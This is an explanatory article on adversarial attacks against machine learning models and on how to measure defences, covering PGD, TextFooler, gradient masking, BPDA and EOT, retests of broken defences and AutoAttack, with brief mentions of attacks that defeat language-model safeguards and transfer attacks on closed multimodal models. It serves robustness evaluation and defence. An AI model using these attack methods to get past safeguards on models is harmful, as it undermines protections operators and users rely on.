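# Choosing and comparing defences against adversarial attacks: measured robustness and what each defence costs

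## Adversarial examples, attackers and the defences available

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or designed to make a machine learning model, such as an image classifier, spam filter or chatbot, give a wrong or unwanted output. A model can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on these. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2004, when spam filters were the usual target, and have proposed many defences, but most later proved ineffective. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cited more than a dozen papers showing that earlier defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. The defences that do work may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, take more computing time or reject legitimate requests, so choosing among them requires measuring these drawbacks as well as the protection.

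An attacker may want to pass off a malicious program as harmless or get an advertisement past an ad blocker. Testing a model against attacks can also be useful when nobody is likely to attack it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it, whereas a deliberate search may succeed.

Attackers use adversarial examples against a trained model while it is in use. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, is a separate problem with its own defences.

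### A panda and a film review

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. The classifier's confidence was 57.7% for the panda before the change and 99.3% for the gibbon after it, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the pattern is too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

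Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε (epsilon) and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. If the picture has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,000, about the number of values in a small colour photograph, the total shifts by 10.5, although no single value has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size shifts the total very little, because its effects mostly cancel out. The method also works on neural networks, because they behave enough like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly. The attacker then uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient is a list of numbers showing, for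 each input value, how the model's error would change if that value rose a little.

Text can't be changed in such tiny steps, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms. One film review in the paper's tests described characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative gave the new version the opposite label.

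The program first deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's confidence. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest. If any of them flip the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next most influential word. On IMDB film reviews, this cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

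That result probably overstates the weakness. A reworded review is a fair test only if it keeps its meaning, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that many of TextFooler's rewordings changed the meaning, were ungrammatical, or would make a reader suspicious. But human judges recruited by Jin and colleagues gave the original and altered sentences the same label for 92% of a sample of short film reviews, so the attack exposes a real weakness even if the reported number is too high.

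Much larger models are vulnerable too. According to *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), adding a remark that cats sleep most of their lives to a maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer from models built to reason step by step. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants.

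### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Nobody can defend a model against an attacker with no limits, who could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon or tamper with the computer that runs the classifier. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

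*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which are harder because the model must give the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, therefore means little by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on machines acting in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different goals or threat models.

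The threat model usually sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that it allows. A norm measures a change across thousands of pixel values as a single number. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, found by squaring every change, adding up the squares and taking the square root. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) writes the attacker's limit as ‖x − x_adv‖_p < ε, where x is the original input, x_adv is the altered one, and p is 2 or ∞.

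Research on images very often uses a budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

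An ℓ2 budget permits a different set of changes from an ℓ∞ budget. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image holds 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8 steps, as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. That exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same ℓ2 budget would allow the attacker to move a single number by 127 steps, which is far beyond the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other. How strict a given ε is also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, on scanned handwritten digits because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

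Real attackers are not restricted to changes that are small under some norm. A malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage, and the sentence about cats is not a small change numerically. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum, because a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Passing the test does not prove that a model would withstand such an attacker.

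Finally, attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can compute gradients directly, as in the panda case. In a black-box attack, the model's inner workings are hidden, and the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. TextFooler is a black-box attack because it needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. Some attacks fall between the two, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even query the model.

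Tests of a defence should normally be white-box. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. A defender may not rely on keeping the design secret, but may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

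Once the threat model is set, two numbers describe a model's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within the budget. A classifier that labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and keeps 550 of those correct under attack, has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 55%. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because the result depends on how good the attack was.

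### Ordinary security comes first

Before retraining a model, developers can add protections around it that need fewer resources. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, set out these measures in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). It published a revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, on 22 May 2024 (DataGuidance, *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles*, 2024). The measures work with almost any model, and most leave its answers to ordinary inputs unchanged. Some also limit the damage from a successful attack, which matters because, according to the revised edition, complete security is never possible.

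Several defences make the attacker's search harder. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review when attacking BERT. Restricting who may query the model, and how fast, makes such a search impractical for most strangers. Logging also helps, because an attacker in the middle of a search often sends queries much faster than a normal user, which leaves a pattern that staff can investigate. The operator can also return only a label, withholding the confidence scores that TextFooler uses to guide its search. The NCSC notes that attacks using only the final output remain possible but are more difficult.

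Input filters can reject text with known signs of an attack, or flag inputs unlike those the model is meant to receive. The NCSC says even JPEG compression can sometimes spoil an attack that relies on tiny changes to an image. Filters need regular review because attackers learn to get past them.

The remaining measures assume that the model will sometimes fail. One is to limit what the model can access. The NCSC gives the example of an attacker persuading a chat assistant to reveal private data, which would be impossible if the assistant had no access to that data. Another is to put fixed rules outside the model, so that a payment system, for example, holds any transfer above a certain sum whatever the model's output. The 2022 edition notes that such rules may also limit the benefit of using the model.

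The NCSC also advises operators to publish less about their systems, which seems to clash with Kerckhoffs' principle. The two are compatible if secrecy is treated only as a way to slow attackers down. That delay is useful, but nobody should rely on secrecy when estimating how robust a model is.

Keeping a model secret can offer little protection against transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on his own model and then sends it to the victim. The defender has no long run of suspicious queries to log or throttle. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that accept both images and text. It used 1,000 pairs of images for each model, each pair containing an original and the image the attacker wanted the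 model to see instead. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method. Access controls also don't protect a model inside a product sold to the public, because a buyer can take the product apart. The NCSC warns that an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them.

For some systems, then, the model itself has to withstand attack. As a rule of thumb, the 2022 edition suggests that the requirements could include adversarial training where the operator cannot control the inputs and a wrong answer would be catastrophic. A vehicle that reads road signs might meet that test, but a photo-sorting app would not. The same edition warns that many academic defences "may be imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain", which is a good reason to examine the evidence closely before adopting one.

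There are four main kinds of defence. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs that the developer generates along the way. Input transformation and purification try to remove the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model, for example by compressing an image or passing it through a generative model. Certified defences come with a proof, or a high-confidence statistical guarantee, that no change within a given radius alters the answer. Safeguards for language models involve training the model to decline harmful requests, or screening its prompts and answers with separate filters.

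## How robustness is measured

For a budget ε, the formula for robust accuracy is

RA(ε) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

N is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is a change to the input and f is the model. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Making no change is always within the budget, so an input the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

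Testers cannot check every allowed change to an input. On a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Testers instead run an attack, which searches for a change that causes an error. If the attack finds one, the model has failed on that input. If it finds nothing, either the input is robust or the search was too weak, but the tester counts the input as correct either way.

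Attacking a model gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some harmful changes. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and 400 of those 900 are vulnerable to some change within the budget. Its true robust accuracy is 50%, but an attack that finds a harmful change for only 250 of the 400 gives a figure of 65%. A better attack can only lower that figure. A lower bound requires a proof, which certified defences supply.

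### Combining several attacks

A tester who runs several attacks is less likely to miss a weakness, provided they combine the results properly. For example, a tester might run three attacks on the same model. Attacks A and B each succeed on 300 of the 900 pictures, and 200 of these are the same pictures. Attack C succeeds on only 60, all of which A also defeats. The model still gets 600 pictures right under A, 600 under B and 840 under C, an average of 68%.

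A real attacker can try all three attacks on each picture and use whichever works. Together, A and B fool the model on 400 pictures, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. The 68% average overstates security by 18 points, partly because it includes C, a useless attack. Without C, the average would have been 60%. Adding an attack can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Worst-case accuracy over N inputs is (1/N) × Σᵢ minₐ sₐ(xᵢ), where sₐ(xᵢ) is 1 if the model still gets input xᵢ right under attack a, and 0 if not. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-input figure, partly because it avoids unhelpful comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. They add that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to the worst-case figure, so the 10-point gap in this example is larger than usual.

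When an attack is run more than once, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, applied this rule to three runs of projected gradient descent (PGD), each from a random starting point. PGD takes many small steps in the direction that raises the model's error and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget after each step.

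### Attack success rate

The same test can give quite different attack success rates, depending on how the tester counts. The classifier described earlier had 90% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, so the attack turned 350 of its 900 correct answers into wrong ones. If the tester leaves out the 100 images that were misclassified before the attack, the success rate is 350/900, or 38.9%. If the tester includes them and counts every wrong answer as a success, it is 450/1,000, or 45%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original correctly. In some, any change of label counts, so even a change from a wrong answer to the right one would be a success for the attacker.

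Leaving out the misclassified images makes sense because the attacker had nothing to break there, but it can make a poor model look safe. Suppose a second defence gets only 700 images right and keeps 500 of them under attack. The attack's success rate is then 200/700, or 28.6%, which looks better than the first defence's 38.9%. Yet the second defence classifies 50 fewer images correctly under attack and 200 fewer without one.

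If the attack success rate is calculated only over images the model classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). For the first classifier, that is 0.9 × 0.611, or 55%. The formula doesn't work for targeted attacks, because an attack that causes a misclassification into a class other than the attacker's target counts as a failure, even though the model's answer is wrong.

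### Robustness curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing figures for a single budget with a curve, which usually plots robust accuracy against the budget, ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Two curves can still cross. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 images, grouped by the smallest change that makes the model wrong.

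| Smallest change that causes an error | Images, defence A | Images, defence B |
|---|---|---|
| None (already wrong) | 100 | 200 |
| 3/255 | 200 | 250 |
| 6/255 | 600 | 150 |
| 10/255 | 100 | 400 |

Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε to be misclassified. Without an attack, A scores 90% and B 80%. A still leads by 70% to 55% at a budget of 4/255, but at 8/255 it drops to 10% while B scores 40%. Most images need a change between 4/255 and 8/255 to fool A, whereas the changes needed to fool B vary more widely.

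Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among real defences. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
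| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the error | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest, so the ranking depends on the budget. Testing at a few more budgets would not fully solve this problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there can be two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. They also checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

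A defence can also fit the attack budget used in its training too closely. Durgule trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, one against attacks of ε = 0.1 and the other against ε = 0.2. Tested at 0.1, they scored 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, the first fell to 8.4% while the second kept 68.2%, a difference that testing only at 0.1 would have missed.

Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes to judge which budgets make sense for which data. The closest pair of handwritten digits were 0.88 apart, but the closest pair of German traffic signs were only 0.07 apart. On the signs, a budget of 0.3 would let an attacker turn some pictures into pictures of a different sign, and no classifier should resist that change.

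### The smallest change that works

Two kinds of attack can supply the data for a curve. *AttackBench* (2024) separates fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximise error within a given ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and counting the distances above each ε gives the whole curve.

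*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced one such attack. It searches within a radius of the original image, shrinking the radius when it finds an error and widening it when it doesn't. It returns the smallest successful change it found. The true minimum may be smaller, so these curves are upper bounds too.

Because different minimum-norm attacks do best on different images, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined seven of them in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The attacks cover four norms: ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ0 (the number of values changed) and ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). For each image, they kept the shortest distance that any attack found. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, shows worst-case accuracy per input at every budget.

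Running the whole pool takes a lot of computing time, so Scionis and colleagues also built faster combinations. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives computing time to whichever attack brings the result closest to the frontier for the time spent. They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. Over the whole curve, their largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on all 13 models in the ℓ1 norm, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack does not output distances, so they had to estimate its curve from about ten budgets per model.

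The gain is smaller at the budgets researchers normally use. In the ℓ2 norm, the combination lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and one model's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger, and the new combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models. The new method therefore offers no clear advantage for reporting a single figure at ℓ∞ 8/255. It is mainly useful for showing what happens at other budgets. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

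One way to rank defences without choosing a budget is to compare the areas under their curves. Each defence's score is its area as a percentage of the area for an ideal defence, which does as well on each image as the best real defence in the pool. The top CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ norm scored 87.7%, but the same model came 16th of 20 in ℓ2. Because the ideal depends on the pool, adding a strong new defence can lower the others' scores.

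The area under the curve also doesn't show at which budgets a defence is strong. It equals the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, counting zero for images the model already gets wrong. In the invented example above, this average is 5.2/255 for A and 5.65/255 for B, so B would rank first even though A is better at every budget below 6/255. A is the better choice if the expected attacks are small.

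### Estimating robustness without an attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to measure robustness without relying on attacks. Their CLEVER score estimates a distance within which no change to the input can alter the model's answer. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 6 points above its score for "dog", and this lead cannot shrink by more than 3 points per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 2 units can turn the answer into "dog". Repeating the calculation for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a safe distance.

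The hard part is finding the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink. CLEVER estimates it by computing gradients at random points around the image, in 500 batches of 1,024. It keeps the steepest gradient from each batch and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest one anywhere nearby.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds every input value before the model receives it. The output is then flat except at sudden jumps, so random sampling almost never finds a slope. CLEVER therefore gives the model a high robustness score, although the model is about as easy to fool as before. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without making the model robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions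 with sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp satisfies the theory and leaves the score just as misleading, with no warning to the user.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded with a version that replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps only if the tester knows which part of the model causes the problem. The original experiments are also evidence against treating the score as a guarantee. Attacks on Inception-v3, an image classifier, succeeded with changes smaller than the supposedly safe distance on up to 25% of images, though Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small. CLEVER may give a rough indication of robustness, but it cannot replace a strong attack or a proof.

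### Sampling error

Even with a perfect attack, measured robust accuracy would be uncertain because the test images are only a sample. For a measured robust accuracy p on n images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the margin takes four times as many images. At 50% robust accuracy, the margin is about ±3.1 percentage points on 1,000 images and ±1 point on 10,000.

Strong attacks are slow, so testers often run them on fewer images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used 512 images because its defence needs 50 to 150 evaluations of the model for each step of an attack. As a check, it compared existing defences' scores on those 512 images with their scores on the full test set. One classifier scored 31.1% on the sample and 29.2% on the full set, a difference well within the margin of error of about ±4 points.

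The margin-of-error formula is inaccurate for very small samples. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that detected 11 of 12 models known to mask their gradients. The formula puts the tool's detection rate at 92% ± 16 points, which extends above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range of roughly 60% to 100%, too wide to show that it is reliable.

The margin of error accounts only for which images were sampled. If a weak attack gives a robust accuracy of 65% for a model whose true figure is 50%, testing 10,000 images will narrow the margin to ±0.9 points, but the estimate will still be about 15 points too high.

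Comparisons between two defences are more precise when both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose one defence beats another by 3 points on 1,000 shared images. If their results differ on 100 images, with 65 favouring the first defence and 35 the second, the margin of error is about ±2 points and the lead is probably real. If they differ on 400, split 215 to 185, the margin of error is ±3.9 points and the lead could easily be chance. Testers who publish the result for each image, not just the totals, let others make this calculation.

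## When a robustness figure can be believed

Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it, find that the attacks fail on most inputs, and conclude that the model is robust. That conclusion depends on three conditions. The attacks must have run on the defended model itself, without bugs and within the stated budget. For each input, the attacks must have been able to find a harmful change if one existed. And someone who knows the defence must not be able to devise a much better attack. Published evaluations have gone wrong on each of these points.

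Surviving an attack is stronger evidence that a defence is robust if the attack exposes most defences that don't work. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new defences are robust and always survive the attack. If the attack exposes only half of the other 90, then 45 bad defences survive along with the 10 good ones, and a surviving defence has an 18% chance of being robust. If the attack exposes 95% of the bad ones, that chance rises to 69%.

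### Projected gradient descent as a test

Most evaluations use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the standard benchmark attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, one step of it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.

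The red value of 120 from the earlier example had to stay between 112 and 128. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, which might put this value at 123. With a step size of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The other values in the image move at the same time, and the red value comes back down if their changes reverse the sign of its gradient.

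The attack on the panda, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step instead. PGD recalculates its direction at each step, so it is much better at fooling models trained to resist attack. Testers usually repeat PGD from several random starting points.

Taking more steps doesn't necessarily make the test stronger. Durgule took 20 steps of ε/4 each and found that the loss stopped rising before the end. But *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that a fixed step size often makes the loss level off below what a better-tuned attack would reach. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the attack has found the most harmful change.

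The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. In a model with two classes, the gradient of this loss is proportional to 1 − p. If the correct class scores 5 points more than the other, 1 − p is about 0.007, which leaves a gradient large enough for PGD to follow. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 10, the model still classifies every image the same way, but 1 − p drops to about 2 × 10⁻²² and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry for this reason. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

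### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking can be accidental, as in a badly scaled model, but some defences cause it by design. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner identified three causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

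An attacker can get around all of these. If one step has no slope, they can run the model unchanged but compute the gradient as if a similar, smooth function replaced that step, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, they can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the computation is too long, they can rewrite the problem in terms of variables whose gradients are easier to compute.

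Testers can often detect masking from the results alone. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack is working:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited and the attacker could simply swap in another picture.
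- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up an adversarial example that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

If a test shows a warning sign, the attack failed and the true robustness remains unknown. The attack may also have failed without a warning sign, since Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case. Testers also can't judge robustness from how smoothly an attack runs. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on his two adversarially trained networks and found similar loss curves and gradient directions, although one network was far more robust than the other.

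Reviewers still miss these signs. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the defended model in that paper's results did better under attack than without one, an anomaly that a language model correctly picked out. A bug in the evaluation code caused it. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) reports that changing one line of that code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

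### The retests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues retested all nine defences from ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept to each paper's own threat model and used BPDA and EOT where necessary. Seven of the nine defences depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

The table shows robust accuracy for the defences with comparable figures from before and after. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking of the defences.

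| Defence | As published | After the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (the strongest) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purification method | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also fell to 0%. A method for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers had not intended as a defence, fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, another purification method, was the only one that fell partly, keeping 55% on handwritten digits. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

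Thermometer encoding shows how masking can mislead a careful developer. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only in sudden jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The developers knew this and built a special attack, and a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against it. Their own results contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy further, to 67%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps when computing gradients and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. This is probably because the model had trained on the developers' weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

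Attacks broke randomised defences just as easily. The original test of activation pruning used a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step defeated the defence. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible", but attackers carried one out using EOT.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented every one.

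Four of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples (The Odds are Odd, Temporal Dependency, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, and Turning a Weakness into a Strength). Three altered or reconstructed the input (Sparse Fourier Transform, Mixup Inference and ME-Net), and three combined several networks (Ensemble Diversity, EMPIR and Error Correcting Codes). The rest changed the network's internal functions (k-Winners-Take-All), its training loss (Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy) or the type of classifier (Generative Classifiers). For most of the thirteen, accuracy under attack fell to the level of a baseline model, so the defence added no robustness.

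Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed cannot be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they had picked, whatever the outcome. They also sent their findings to the developers before publishing them, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

The original tests had failed although most of them included an adaptive attack. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal, which can happen even with cross-entropy. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 20% and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The model is still right, but the loss is 1.61. If it gives the correct label 45% and one wrong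 label 55%, the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. Because the first outcome has the higher loss, an attack that maximises loss could fail to find a misclassified input even if its search were perfect.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. For example, Tramèr and colleagues beat several detectors by altering the input until the network's internal representation of it matched that of an ordinary image from another class, so a detector that looks for unusual representations would not flag it. They also found that combining adversarial training with many of the defences gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

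No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Language models may change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) measures whether a language model can break such defences without human help. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks have since defeated safeguards for language models as well.

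Retests can contain errors too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examined a 2024 attack on a defence that combines an image's representations at several resolutions. The attack's code allowed perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated budget of 8/255. When the attack was kept within that budget, the defence retained some of its robustness.

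### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks need an expert's time, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that anyone can run as a minimum test without choosing settings.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points that get closer together (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100 steps). If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It therefore searches widely at first and concentrates on promising areas later.

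The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10 gives −20/40, which is also −0.5, so a developer cannot hide the gradient by rescaling the scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

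The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again aiming at nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. Because it doesn't need gradients, it can expose a model that only masks its gradients.

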